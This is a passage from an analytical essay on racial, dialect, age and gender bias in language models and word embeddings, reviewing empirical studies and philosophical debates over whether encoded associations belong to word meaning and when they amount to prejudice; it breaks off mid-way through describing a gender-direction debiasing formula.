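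Naming the dialect made the gap even larger. In contrast, Hofmann and colleagues had found that models gave favourable answers when the prompt named African Americans. They asked about the group in general, though, while Kondapally and colleagues put a dialect label next to a particular tweet. Still, the new result means that an explicit label can't be relied on to make a model more careful.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) extends the dialect comparison to 19 models that labelled texts for researchers, for example by judging whether a message was angry or toxic. When models wrote in the dialect themselves, *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) found stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing, but a more positive sentiment than in text by people.

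### Age and gender

The studies so far compare models with human stereotypes or with an even split. Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, tested an association that can be checked against facts. The American census shows no systematic age difference between men and women in the workforce. Yet in nearly 1.4 million images and videos from sites including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, women were younger than men. For celebrities on the film site IMDb, whose real ages are public, the difference was 6.5 years.

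Text showed the same pattern. Guilbeault and colleagues placed 3,495 social categories, such as "intern" and "chairman of the board", on a line from female to male and another from young to old in GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. Categories closer to the male end also tended to be closer to the old end, with a correlation of 0.87. Eight other language models gave similar results. The 3,495 categories may not be 3,495 independent pieces of evidence, though, because if the two lines point in nearly the same direction, as overlapping lines did in Gemma 3, almost any set of words will score similarly on both.

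They then had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using men's and women's names matched for popularity, ethnicity and apparent age. On average, the women in these résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.9 years less experience.

When the model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants scored higher, and scores rose more with age for men than for women. The difference was about 0.04 points per year of age, or less than one point over twenty years. Since most scores were above 90, a difference of that size could still change the order of a shortlist. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men, so the model did not simply favour men. These results date from June 2024. In the test with Chilean surnames, the surnames had almost no effect on applicants' scores in two newer models, but that test varied social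 class, not gender.

Guilbeault and colleagues also tested whether such material affects people. They randomly assigned 459 Americans to search Google Images for either occupations or unrelated things such as apples, then asked them to estimate the average age of people in each occupation. Compared with participants who searched for unrelated things, those who picked a photograph of a woman for an occupation guessed 1.75 years lower, and those who picked a man guessed 0.64 years higher. Random assignment makes this better evidence of influence than a correlation between countries. But participants chose their own photographs, so someone who already imagined a young woman in the job may have picked a photograph of one.

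### Newer models

Many models now write out intermediate steps before they answer, which developers call reasoning. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the word-pairing test with and without it. They used the fifteen stereotypes for which they say the original study found consistent bias, four fewer than the nineteen in the preprint, and ran each one 50 times per model. These are the average scores, where 0 means no association:

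| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.59 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The strong associations that Bai and colleagues found in nearly every model therefore no longer hold for o3 or for Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning. They still hold for the other OpenAI model and for Claude Opus 4.1 without reasoning. The OpenAI row compares two different models, so something other than reasoning may explain part of that drop. The Claude row is a cleaner test because it compares the same model with and without reasoning. Across all the models, reasoning had the largest effect on the link between race and guilt, and almost none on skin tone, where the labels are words like "dark" and "light".

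Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitBBQ*, tested eleven models with the BBQ questions. In half the tests the text named the group. In the others it gave a hint, such as "Person A prays namaz" for a Muslim or "Person A has wrinkles" for an old person. The correct answer to the questions in this table is always that nobody can tell. The bias score is 0 if the model never guesses, or if its guesses are evenly split between stereotypical and counter-stereotypical answers:

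| Model | Correct, group named | Correct, group hinted at | Bias, named | Bias, hinted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 98% | 68% | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 97% | 76% | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GPT-5-mini | 89% | 42% | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87% | 30% | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86% | 21% | 0.06 | 0.39 |

The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the other six open-weight models did about as badly. GPT-5-mini also guessed more than half the time when it had only a hint, but by the scoring formula somewhat fewer than six in ten of its guesses were stereotypical, compared with about three-quarters of Llama's. The first three are small, cheap models, and Vedula and colleagues tested them on only 600 questions, so the results may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026.

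The eight open-weight models showed by far the most bias on caste, averaging 0.60. Three of them scored 0.31 or more on gender, well above the averages for region (0.15) and religion (0.11), although Vedula and colleagues describe gender as the least affected.

They also report a reversed bias score of -0.50 on region for Llama 3.3 70B when a passage named people's regions and did contain the answer. They interpret this as over-correction in response to the label. That is doubtful, because the model answered 97% of such questions correctly across all topics, which leaves few errors to produce such a large reversal. The region passages may just have contained more cases where the stereotype was false.

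### Why do direct and indirect tests disagree?

Later training may change only how a model expresses its learned associations, leaving the associations themselves in place. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 supports this, since human feedback improved what the model wrote about African Americans but barely changed the adjectives it linked with their dialect. Kondapally and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions of a tweet the same ratings. This narrowed the gap for several traits when the model rated tweets one at a time, but did not consistently do so when it rated them side by side.

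The indirect tests may measure something other than prejudice. Someone who has to divide "wedding" and "salary" between Julia and Ben may follow the stereotype because they have no other information. The score would then show that the person knows the stereotype, not that they believe it. Bai and colleagues partly accept this. They don't necessarily want a model to score zero, because that might mean it can't recognise stereotypes at all. Knowing more stereotypes would also explain why their larger models scored higher.

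*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence because it compares the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version that Meta trained further. In a direct test, the models rated statements linking "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons. In an indirect test, the models paired the words, and an unbiased model would give the stereotypical answer half the time.

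| Test | Base model | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, agreement with the stereotype | 49.6% | 8.1% |
| Indirect, "black" and "white" | 64.1% | 91.4% |

If further training only hid the association, the indirect figure should have stayed near 64%. Instead it rose, plausibly because "black" can mean a colour or a race. When the prompt stated that the words were colours, the further-trained model gave the stereotypical answer 93.6% of the time, almost the same as before. When the prompt instead used names typical of Black and White Americans, the figure fell to 38.5%, reversing the association. Sun and colleagues inspected the internal vectors of a smaller Llama 3 model and found that further training had made it treat "black" and "white" in these prompts mainly as colours.

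Sun and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't represent "black" and "white" as races, so its training against racism doesn't take effect. But if it represents the words as colours, then pairing "black" with "revolver" or "guilty" may reflect the colour of guns and an old symbolism of light and dark. English speakers may well have connected that symbolism with race, but a high score doesn't show that the model will treat a Black applicant worse. Colour can't fully explain the pairings, though. When Sun and colleagues replaced the smaller model's vectors for the two words with ones from a prompt about race, stereotypical answers fell only from 97.3% to 71.2%, still well above half.

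The second explanation therefore accounts for much of the "black" and "white" result, one of the most striking in this literature. It works less well for dialect, because a second, innocent meaning can't explain why models respond differently to two tweets that mean the same thing. The difference in dialect also affected the jobs and verdicts the models chose, as well as the adjectives. Here the evidence favours the view that the associations survive later training, at least in the models tested so far.

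In another experiment that bears on both explanations, Apsel and Jones replaced the social groups with words that people rate as neutral but that usually appear near pleasant or unpleasant words. "Cause" tends to occur near words like "damage" and "illness", and "restore" near words like "peace" and "health". Taken together, the four models without reasoning paired such words with pleasant and unpleasant ones accordingly, and reasoning made no significant difference. Reasoning lowered scores only for social stereotypes, which suggests that the models were applying values from their later training and had not lost the underlying statistics. The result also shows that a model can have an indirect association that doesn't involve prejudice. A score can't show whether the unpleasantness around "cause" belongs to the meaning of the word or only to the sentences in which people use it.

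## Is an encoded association part of what a word means?

A dictionary can define the verb "cause" as "bring about" without mentioning anything unpleasant, since good things have causes too. But *Distributional semantics in linguistic and cognitive research* (Lenci, 2008) describes experiments in which Onnis and colleagues found that the verb's frequent use for bad events affects how people process sentences containing it. The unpleasantness could therefore be part of the word's meaning, or people might write more about the causes of illness than of health. It is similarly unclear whether the expectation that a nurse is a woman is part of what "nurse" means.

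### Bryson's argument

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who co-wrote the WEAT papers, says in a University of Bath announcement of the *Science* paper that people don't usually think of implicit biases as part of what a word means, "but our research shows they are". In *We Didn't Prove Prejudice Is True (A Role for Consciousness)*, Bryson (2017) reasons that a word "can be said to mean exactly how it is used", and an embedding summarises how people use words. On this view, if the embedding links women's names with weddings, that link is part of what the names mean.

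The argument depends on three claims: that a word's meaning is nothing more than its use, that its use is the set of contexts in which it appears, and that those contexts link some groups with stereotyped attributes. WEAT results are evidence only for the third claim.

The claim that meaning is use is a definition, and Bryson has sometimes presented it as one. In *Embodiment versus memetics*, Bryson (2007) defines "semantics" as how a word is used, but marks the term with a subscript and says the definition applies only within the article. In a 2016 post about the first WEAT paper, Bryson writes that even visceral reactions are part of a word's meaning "if we define meaning this way". That paper's title stated that semantics learned from text "necessarily" contain human biases, which makes sense under this definition, since a program could not learn the meanings without the biases. The *Science*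 title omits "necessarily", but the Bath announcement leaves out the condition that meaning be defined this way, and so presents a consequence of the definition as a discovery.

Some evidence supports the definition. The 2007 article points out that distances between word vectors predict how quickly people respond to a word after seeing a related one, and that blind people use words like "see" much as sighted people do. Text evidently contains much of what people know about words, but neither finding shows that it contains all of it.

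Bryson's argument needs two claims to be true in the same sense of "use": that a word's meaning is its use, and that its use is the set of contexts in which it appears. The second claim is easy to overlook, but using a word also involves applying it to things. Lenci borrows the philosopher Diego Marconi's distinction between inferential competence, such as knowing that cats are animals, and referential competence, such as being able to pick out a cat. Someone who has read many pages about aardvarks may still fail to recognise one at the zoo. If "use" includes picking out aardvarks, meaning may well be use, but a corpus doesn't contain all of it. A corpus does contain a word's use if that covers only the surrounding words, but fewer people will agree that there is nothing more to meaning.

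### Weak, causal and strong readings

The dispute is partly about how to read the distributional hypothesis. In what Lenci calls its weak version, a word's meaning, whatever that may be, influences where people use the word, so the contexts are clues to the meaning. In Lenci's strong version, meeting a word in many contexts helps to form a person's mental representation of it. "Causal reading" is a clearer name for this version, because it is a claim about causes. "Strong reading" is best kept for a more radical reading, described by Arseniev-Koehler, on which a word's meaning is its pattern of use.

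| Reading | How contexts relate to meaning | What follows if "nurse" often appears near "she" |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | They are clues to it | The word may imply a woman, or most nurses in the texts may be women |
| Causal | They help to form a reader's idea of the word | Readers may learn to expect a woman |
| Strong | They are the meaning | "Nurse" partly means a woman |

Only the strong reading leads to Bryson's conclusion. The causal reading is not enough, because people can learn a word and an expectation together without confusing them. A child who learned "nurse" in a hospital may always connect the word with the smell of disinfectant, but nobody would include that smell in the word's definition.

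Sahlgren (2008), in *The distributional hypothesis*, defends the strong reading by drawing on Saussure, who compared language to chess. A piece is a bishop because it moves differently from the other pieces, and a word's value likewise consists of its differences from other words. Words have a syntagmatic relation if they combine, like "wolf" and "hungry" in "the wolf is hungry", and a paradigmatic relation if one could replace the other, like "hungry" and "thirsty". First-order co-occurrence captures syntagmatic relations, and second-order co-occurrence captures paradigmatic ones. Critics object that a model built from co-occurrence counts can't contain full meanings. Sahlgren calls this objection irrelevant because a structuralist account of language recognises no meaning beyond the relations between words.

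This reply works only for someone who already accepts structuralism. Sahlgren's conclusion is also narrower than Bryson's. He writes that the models contain "the meanings that are in the text", not those in our heads or in the world, and that different texts would produce an entirely different model. When Brunet and colleagues removed about a thousand articles from their *New York Times* corpus, the association between science and men reversed. On the strong reading, this changed what words like "astronomy" meant in that corpus. A structuralist can accept this, but most speakers would say that the word kept its meaning and appeared in fewer articles about men.

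Even Harris says, in a passage that Sahlgren quotes in a note, that linguists cannot fully define a word's meaning from the words that occur with it.

### The octopus and the postage stamp

A more basic objection is that text alone contains no meanings. Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains that they use "form" for anything observable in language, such as marks or bytes, and "meaning" for a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

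In their thought experiment, an octopus eavesdrops on two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. It may use "coconut" without a mistake, but if it had to find a coconut, knowing which words occur together would not help, because that knowledge links "coconut" only to other words.

If Bender and Koller are right, an embedding contains no meanings, so inspecting one can't show that a stereotype is part of a word's meaning. This would defeat Bryson's argument, but her conclusion could still be true, because the two people on land know what coconuts are, and the meanings they give to words might include stereotypes.

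Piantadosi and Hill (2022) reply in *Meaning without reference in large language models* that reference, the relation between a word and what it stands for, can't determine meaning. "Justice" doesn't stand for an object anyone can point to, and people understand "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. A country could make its postage stamps out of clear glass, or sell and track them entirely online, and they would still be stamps because of how they relate to payment, letters and delivery. On this theory, a concept's meaning lies mainly in its conceptual role, the way it relates to other concepts. Text contains evidence about these relations because people's concepts shaped the text. The octopus has an incomplete concept of a coconut because it doesn't know what one looks like, just as people had an incomplete concept of water before anyone discovered that water is H₂O.

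This theory leaves room for associations in meaning. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a concept's role, and they mention valence, or how good or bad something seems, as another. The negative valence of "vermin" could then be part of the word's meaning. But they also hold that we can't infer a system's meanings from its training data and must examine how its internal states relate to each other, so counting words in a corpus would not be enough. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), theories of conceptual role have traditionally also required sensitivity to inference and to how concepts combine.

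We can tell a definition from a stereotype by checking what a word implies. Lenci points out that "John drives a car" implies "John drives a vehicle", but not the reverse. The cosine of "car" and "vehicle" is the same in either direction, so it can't represent this asymmetry. Similarly, "Robin is a nurse" implies that Robin's job is to look after the sick, but only makes it more likely that Robin is a woman. An embedding may put "nurse" near both "patient" and "she" without distinguishing what the word implies from what it only makes likely.

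Language models can distinguish a stereotype associated with a word from what the word implies, at least when a question is direct. For example, when the text of a BBQ question didn't settle the answer, GPT-4 nearly always replied that it lacked the information. A person who knew the stereotype but didn't think it followed from the word would answer the same way.

### Do a model's words refer to anything?

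Another reply to Bender and Koller accepts that reference matters and argues that language models' words can refer. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023), Mandelkern and Linzen draw on externalism, the view that a word refers to something because of its history in a community, regardless of what the individual speaker knows. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him. A model trained on the community's texts may be able to refer to him in the same way.

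*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) objects that people who borrow a name must intend to use it as others do, and that a model may have no such intention. Saul Kripke, an externalist philosopher, set this condition. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* calls the appeal to history powerful but raises the concern that it makes reference look too thin, like a line from a model's output back through its training data to some object. In contrast, *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) argues that even n-gram models, which choose each word based on the few before it, can produce meaningful text.

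There is also evidence that text contains more about the world than the octopus story assumes. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reports that simple linear maps can match word vectors learned from text with vectors that other models compute from images. If that holds widely enough, the octopus could work out what the islanders' words refer to. The field was split in 2022, when about half of the language-processing researchers in a survey cited by *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

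If externalism is right, it strengthens the case that models' words have meaning but weakens the case that stereotypes are part of that meaning. On this view, a word's history determines what it refers to, not the beliefs people associate with it. Kripke's example was Peano, whom many people know only for axioms of arithmetic that Richard Dedekind had found first. When they use the name, they still refer to Peano. By the same reasoning, "nurse" would refer to nurses of both sexes even if every speaker pictured a woman.

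### The distributional paradox

Grounding is the connection of words to things, perceptions and actions outside language. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, illustrate its absence by imagining someone who knows only what word2vec contains and hears "look, a cat!" The nearest words to "cat" are "cats", "dog" and "kitten". Looking up "cats" leads to "felines", which leads back to "cats", without ever connecting the word to an animal.

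Yet models with this limitation predict how similar people judge two words to be, which words speed up the recognition of others, and some patterns of brain activity. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen call this the distributional paradox. They argue that people have misidentified what the models represent. An embedding describes a community's shared patterns of use and need not describe any speaker's mind, just as a good theory of aerodynamics need not explain how engineers design aircraft. Since people with bodies and senses shaped the language over many generations, its patterns are partly "grounded by proxy".

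They take their account of meaning from the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who argued in 1950 that referring is something people do with expressions. The meaning of an expression is a set of general directions for using it to refer. These directions are public, so a model could capture them without being able to refer to anything itself.

This is a sensible way to understand the WEAT results, and it is close to Bryson's remark, in answers to common questions about the paper, that the biases are part of "our implicit culture" (Bryson). On this view, an association in an embedding is a shared habit of speech, which people can know without agreeing with it. But not every habit of speech is one of the directions for using a word. The directions for "nurse" allow a speaker to use it for a man, though the phrase "male nurse" suggests that some speakers expect a woman unless told otherwise. To find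 out whether that expectation has become a rule of the language, one would have to study how speakers react when someone breaks it, which a cosine doesn't measure.

### Four criticisms of structuralism

Arseniev-Koehler considers whether four long-standing criticisms of structuralism also apply to embeddings. Language models, which compute a new vector for each use of a word, avoid only one of these criticisms, and only partly.

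One criticism is that meaning can't consist only of relations between words. People know that "recession" goes with "money" and "finance", but they can also connect it with a particular event and recognise that event in a chart of share prices. Giving each use of a word its own vector doesn't help if the model still learns only from text. Other kinds of data can help. Word2vec normally puts "apple" nearest to words like "pear" and "fruit", but a version that also learned from sounds put it nearest to "bite", "snack", "chips" and "chew".

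Critics also complain that structuralists reduce too much to binary oppositions. For example, compass directions involve two oppositions at once, and people may grade beauty from ugly through plain to gorgeous. Newer vectors don't remove the problem, because the researcher still chooses to measure an opposition. On a line from "he" to "she", a word can become more feminine only by becoming less masculine. A word with strong ties to both sexes ends up in the middle, beside words with ties to neither. Arseniev-Koehler suspects that gender fits a binary opposition unusually well, which may be one reason embeddings match people's ratings better on gender than on race. If so, methods that work for gender stereotypes may not work for others.

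Giving each use of a word its own vector does the most to address the criticism that words don't have one coherent meaning. In 2019, Ethayarajh found that a single vector could explain, on average, less than 5% of the variation in the vectors for a word's separate uses. Still, for many practical tasks, separate vectors for each use are only slightly better than one vector per word. Meaning also varies with things outside the sentence. For example, how people interpret "awesome" depends on their age, gender and even neighbourhood. Arseniev-Koehler therefore concludes that these models still miss differences that depend on who is speaking, where and why.

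The remaining criticism is that structuralists study language as though it didn't change. Because word2vec learns window by window, a researcher could feed it documents in order of date and save the vectors at intervals to track changes in meaning. But a word that nobody uses for several years will seem not to have changed, and vectors also improve with training, which can look like a change in the language. Giving each use of a word its own vector doesn't solve this either, because the vectors show how uses differ but not how one led to another. This gap matters for the study of prejudice because a neutral term can become an insult, and a group can later adopt the insult as its own name.

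### A pamphlet and an essay

The identity of the speaker matters most when people use the same words for opposite purposes. Suppose that a racist pamphlet about an invented people, the Orvians, contains this sentence:

> Orvians are lazy and dishonest, and they live in poverty because they hate work.

An essay denouncing the pamphlet replies:

> The pamphlet calls Orvians lazy and dishonest, but Orvians live in poverty because nobody will hire them.

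With a window of five words on each side of "Orvians", a program would record these co-occurrences:

| | lazy | dishonest | poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pamphlet | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Essay | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The essay adds twice as much as the pamphlet to the link between Orvians and laziness, only because the essayist names the Orvians twice, while the pamphleteer names them once and then writes "they". The essay also links them with "poverty", one of the unpleasant words in the WEAT. Converting the counts to PMI would not correct this, because PMI is calculated from the same counts.

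Combining the vectors of several words doesn't necessarily capture who did what to whom. Lenci notes that adding up the vectors of a sentence's words gives "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" the same representation. The same would be true of "Orvians cheat employers" and "Employers cheat Orvians".

A context-sensitive model can do much better because it accounts for word order. The opening words "The pamphlet calls" can affect the vectors of the words that follow, so the model can represent the insult as somebody else's opinion. A current language model could easily tell a user that the essayist doesn't think Orvians are lazy. But training on either text also makes the model more likely to predict "lazy" near "Orvians", which might affect its output when there is no pamphlet to attribute the insult to. Brunet and colleagues' method for finding influential documents could help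 measure how much denunciations contribute to a stereotype in an embedding, but someone would have to read the most influential documents and sort them by their attitude to the stereotype.

Other differences lie outside the text. "Orvians are lazy" might appear on a placard at a march, on the same placard years later in a museum, or in an Orvian comedian's act for an Orvian audience. A model may be able to tell these uses apart if the corpus includes the museum's label or the comedian's name, but not if it includes only the sentence. The sentence alone lacks part of what Firth called the context of situation.

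Quotations can lose their context even when it is only a few words away. To explain how embeddings work, Bryson takes the five words on either side of "flowers" in one of her own sentences. In that sentence, she quotes the claim that people find flowers more pleasant than insects to say it is "not entirely correct". Those words end at "but", just before the correction, so the program counts "flowers" with "pleasant" even though Bryson is objecting to the claim that connects them.

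Irony may leave even less evidence in the text. "Typical lazy Orvian" is a joke when said to a friend who has just worked through the night, and an insult when a stranger says it about someone asleep on a bench. A novelist would usually describe the scene, but someone texting a friend would not, because the friend already knows what happened.

### What nobody writes down

Writers also leave out what they expect readers to assume, which researchers call reporting bias. Lenci reports that distributional models have obvious difficulty learning the typical colours of things, such as that bananas are yellow. A likely explanation is that people seldom say so, and more often mention a banana's colour when it is green or brown. But Piantadosi and Hill cite a study in which a model trained on text recovered important parts of how colours relate to one another.

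Assumptions about people can go unstated in the same way. A writer who assumes that nurses are women has no reason to write "female nurse", but may write "male nurse" when a man has the job. The assumption therefore increases the direct co-occurrence of "male" with "nurse". Pronouns work against this effect, because a writer who refers back to a nurse in English will often use "he" or "she" and so reveal the unstated assumption. This may be one reason why embeddings still represent "nurse" as feminine.

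An unquestioned prejudice might leave little trace in writing unless grammar requires writers to reveal it. If nobody in a society had ever imagined a woman as a judge, nobody would bother to write that women are unfit to be judges. People would start to write it once others disagreed. The measured association between women and unfitness could therefore grow while the prejudice weakened. So the counts can mislead even when they are treated only as clues, which is a problem for the weak reading as well as the strong one.

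### Denotation, connotation and endorsement

Whether Bryson is right depends on what "meaning" covers. A word denotes the things it correctly applies to, and it connotes the ideas and feelings that people in a community commonly associate with it. "Spinster" denotes an unmarried woman and, for many people, connotes age and disappointment. A speaker endorses an idea by putting it forward as true or right, so a historian who copies "spinster" from a parish register does not endorse the idea that unmarried women are disappointed.

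The evidence doesn't support treating gender as part of what "nurse" denotes. "He is a nurse" isn't contradictory, but "He is a spinster" is. So if Bryson's claim is about denotation, it is false of "nurse". Embedding measures such as WEAT can't settle such cases, because they rely on cosines, which don't distinguish what a word implies from what it suggests.

There is good evidence that encoded associations are part of a word's connotation, at least for gender. In Kozlowski and colleagues' study, embeddings closely matched Americans' ratings of how masculine or feminine words were. The experiments on "cause" suggest that habits of use can affect how people process a word, which fits the causal reading. But word frequency can also change a word's vector, so researchers need separate evidence from people for each connotation.

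Some connotations are also much more firmly attached to a word than others. A slur expresses contempt so regularly that someone who uses it as a neutral name has misunderstood the language. There is good reason to count the contempt as part of the slur's meaning, even though the slur may denote the same people as a polite word. The word "nurse" is associated with women, but someone who calls a man a nurse hasn't misunderstood the word. Both associations might have the same cosine similarity, so the embedding alone would give no reason to treat them differently.

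Co-occurrence counts don't show whether writers endorse an association, since the essay about the Orvians adds to the same totals as the pamphlet. Bryson doesn't claim that they do. One of her examples is the left hand, which people still associate with badness in the IAT, although for centuries hardly anyone in Europe has believed that the left side of the body is bad. She argues that people can reject in explicit discussion what they have absorbed from the language, as they did when they decided that women could have careers. Her claim is defensible if it means that many stereotypes are connotations that competent speakers know and programs can learn from text. It doesn't follow that the speakers believe the stereotypes, or that a program is unjust because it has learned them.

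## When is an association a prejudice, and should it be removed?

If a program can learn a stereotype without being unjust, prejudice requires more than an association, and Caliskan-Islam and colleagues think it requires harm. In their 2016 draft, they use "bias" in its technical machine learning sense, meaning the prior information any system needs to learn. They use "prejudice" to mean a harmful bias, and concede that it is "identifiable only by its negative consequences". Text shows which words occur together, but not what happens to people when software uses those words to rank them. Measuring every association in an embedding would therefore not be enough to identify which ones are prejudices.

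Bryson later wrote that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues were "slightly mortified" by bits of this draft, but she didn't say which. She kept the concession in her later definitions but used different terms. Her 2017 talk *There Is No AI Ethics* defines bias as expectations that come from regularities in experience, a stereotype as a bias based on regularities "we do not wish to persist", and prejudice as acting on a stereotype. Someone who knows what "programmer" means, including that most programmers are men, has a bias. The same knowledge is a stereotype if people want the proportion to change. An employer who acts on it by hiring only men is prejudiced.

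In the draft, an association is a prejudice if it does harm, while in the talk only conduct can be prejudice. Psychologists usually mean something broader by "stereotype". *Stereotypes, Social Psychology of* (Banaji, 2002) traces the term to Walter Lippmann's 1922 book *Public Opinion* and applies it to beliefs, knowledge and expectations about social groups, whether or not anyone wants the facts to change.

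### Three cases

The association between flowers and pleasantness is not a prejudice by either definition, since it harms nobody and nobody wants to remove it. The association between insects and unpleasantness is harder to classify, because people kill harmless beetles out of disgust. Most of us wouldn't call that prejudice, since we don't think a beetle can be treated unjustly, but someone who gives insects moral weight might. Deciding whether an association has harmful consequences therefore requires a view about whose interests matter morally.

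The association between programmers and men is accurate. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues point out that a historian would need this information to infer from old job advertisements whether men or women did the work, while an employer assessing applicants should not use it. The World Economic Forum (2016) describes how a search engine built on word vectors might rank John's website above Mary's for "computer programmer", even if the two sites differ only in names and pronouns. Suppose that 100 programmers have equally good websites and 20 of them are women. If a man's name adds even a tiny amount to the score, all 80 men come before the first woman. The first ten results should include about two women, but they include none. An employer who hires from that page makes the imbalance worse, even though the original association was accurate.

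By the definitions in Bryson's talk, this ranking is prejudice, whatever its designers intended. But Bryson does not always keep to those definitions. In the talk, expecting programmers to be male was only a stereotype. Her later chapter, *The Artificial Intelligence of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, says people have agreed that some things are bad, and gives as an example "that it is sexist to expect programmers to be male". If the expectation itself is wrong, that is a reason to remove it from the embedding, but if only acting on it is wrong, controlling what the software does may be enough.

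The link between White names and pleasant words is a different kind of association, because no statistic about names corresponds to it. Bryson suggests that the names of people who dominate a culture become associated with pleasant things. In the first IAT study, Korean Americans and Japanese Americans each found it easier to pair their own group's names with pleasant words. Liking for one's own group explains that result, but it doesn't explain why African Americans tend to share the preference for White names.

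In the same post, Bryson hypothesizes that stereotypes are real-world regularities that society has decided to change. That fits programmers, but not names or a slander that was never true of the minority it targets. Her hypothesis covers those cases only if habits of speech also count as regularities.

The harm that the association with names could do is easier to describe. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues imagine software that judges film reviews by adding up how pleasant the words are. A review would score lower if the actors had Black names. ConceptNet's *You weren’t supposed to actually implement it, Google* reports similar behaviour in a real product, Google's Perspective, which scores how likely readers are to find a comment "toxic". Perspective gave "Hello, my name is Emily" 4% and the same sentence with "Shaniqua" 21%. It gave a suggestion to get Italian food 9% and one to get Mexican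 food 29%. A website that hid every comment scoring above 20% would have hidden Shaniqua's introduction.

Harm is a workable test of prejudice for software like this, but an incomplete one for people. Most of us would call someone prejudiced if they despised a group all their life, even if they never got the chance to hurt it. Hear This Idea's *Jessie Munton on Prejudice, Perception, and Search Engines* says in its introduction to the interview that people can have patronising or malicious attitudes even when all their explicit factual beliefs are in order. An embedding has only its numbers, with no attitudes behind them, so there is nothing comparable to condemn before somebody uses it.

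### Whose prejudice is it?

An embedding doesn't show which writers of a corpus are prejudiced. The same association could arise if every writer were slightly biased in one direction, or if a tenth were heavily biased and the rest not at all.

Psychologists have a similar dispute about the IAT. Greenwald and Banaji defined implicit attitudes in 1995 as traces of past experience that a person can't accurately identify and that influence how favourably they feel about something. On this view, the attitude belongs to the person. According to Banaji (2004), the critics Arkes and Tetlock define an implicit attitude more strictly, as one that a person "endorses at some level". By their standard, someone who merely knows a stereotype isn't prejudiced.

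*The Bias of Crowds* (Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg, 2017) argues that implicit bias is mainly a feature of situations. This is meant to explain why average scores are robust while an individual's bias is unstable over a few weeks. On this account, a person's surroundings bring some associations to mind more easily than others. What comes to mind for one person varies from day to day, but the average over many people reflects the place they share.

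Historical data provide some support. In slides for the National Academies, *Implicit bias reflects systemic racism*, Payne reports that places where a larger share of the population was enslaved in 1860 have more implicit bias today. Present-day poverty, social mobility and segregation partly explain the correlation, which is 0.37 across counties and 0.64 across states. Payne concludes that reformers should change situations rather than people.

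Connor and Evers (2020), in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)*, reply that ordinary measurement error would produce the same puzzles. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of the variation in scores comes from differences between counties, 35% from lasting differences between people in the same county, and 60% from noise. If 100 people in each county took the test twice, individuals' two scores would correlate at only 0.40, but the two county averages would correlate at about 0.90 because averaging cancels out most of the noise. The averages would be stable even though lasting differences between people accounted for seven times as much of the variation as differences between counties.

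Their argument also offers another reading of Payne's correlations. A state average usually includes more people than a county average and so contains less noise, which could be one reason the correlation is higher for states. But noise can't create a link with slavery where none exists, so places do seem to matter. The two views can also be combined, since people who grow up in a segregated town may acquire a lasting attitude there. For an embedding, a crowd is a better comparison than a person, because the model contains no individuals. It makes sense to attribute the association to a body of writing, and to hold the people who build and use the software responsible for what they do with it.

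The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argues in *Algorithmic Bias* (2021) that software can be biased without storing a belief about a group. Johnson describes a program that predicts whether people are good with computers. It stores examples of people with their ages and a label, "good" or "bad". For each new person, it finds the five stored people closest in age and assigns the label most of them have. If most of the older people in the examples are labelled "bad", the program will give that label to nearly every older newcomer. Yet it only compares ages and counts labels, and contains no rule that old people are bad with computers. Johnson calls this kind of bias "truly implicit".

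Johnson thinks that human minds can work the same way. In Johnson's example, two academics each try to help an elderly colleague, Jan, join a video interview. One believes that old people are bad with computers and says so. The other sincerely believes that they are as good as anyone, but still concludes that Jan needs help, perhaps because she unconsciously compares Jan with people she has met. Evidence that old people are good with computers might correct the first academic, but it wouldn't work on the second, who already believes that they are.

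The argument applies well to embeddings. An embedding stores positions for words, not sentences about women and weddings, and a program can calculate from those positions that women's names lie nearer to "wedding" than men's names do. The argument doesn't show that the calculation is wrong, and Johnson doesn't claim that it does. She uses "bias" neutrally, for whatever lets a system go beyond its evidence. By her definition, a program that tells skis from snowboards by their length and width is biased, and so is a robot that assumes light comes from above.

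### Subtracting a gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed a way to remove gender associations in 2016, in the same paper as the analogy about programmers and homemakers. They scale their gender line, the direction that differences such as "she" minus "he" share, to a length of 1. Call it g. For a word vector w that ought to be neutral, they subtract the part that lies along g and scale the rest back to a length of 1:

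w′ = (w - (w · g) g) / |w - (w · g) g|

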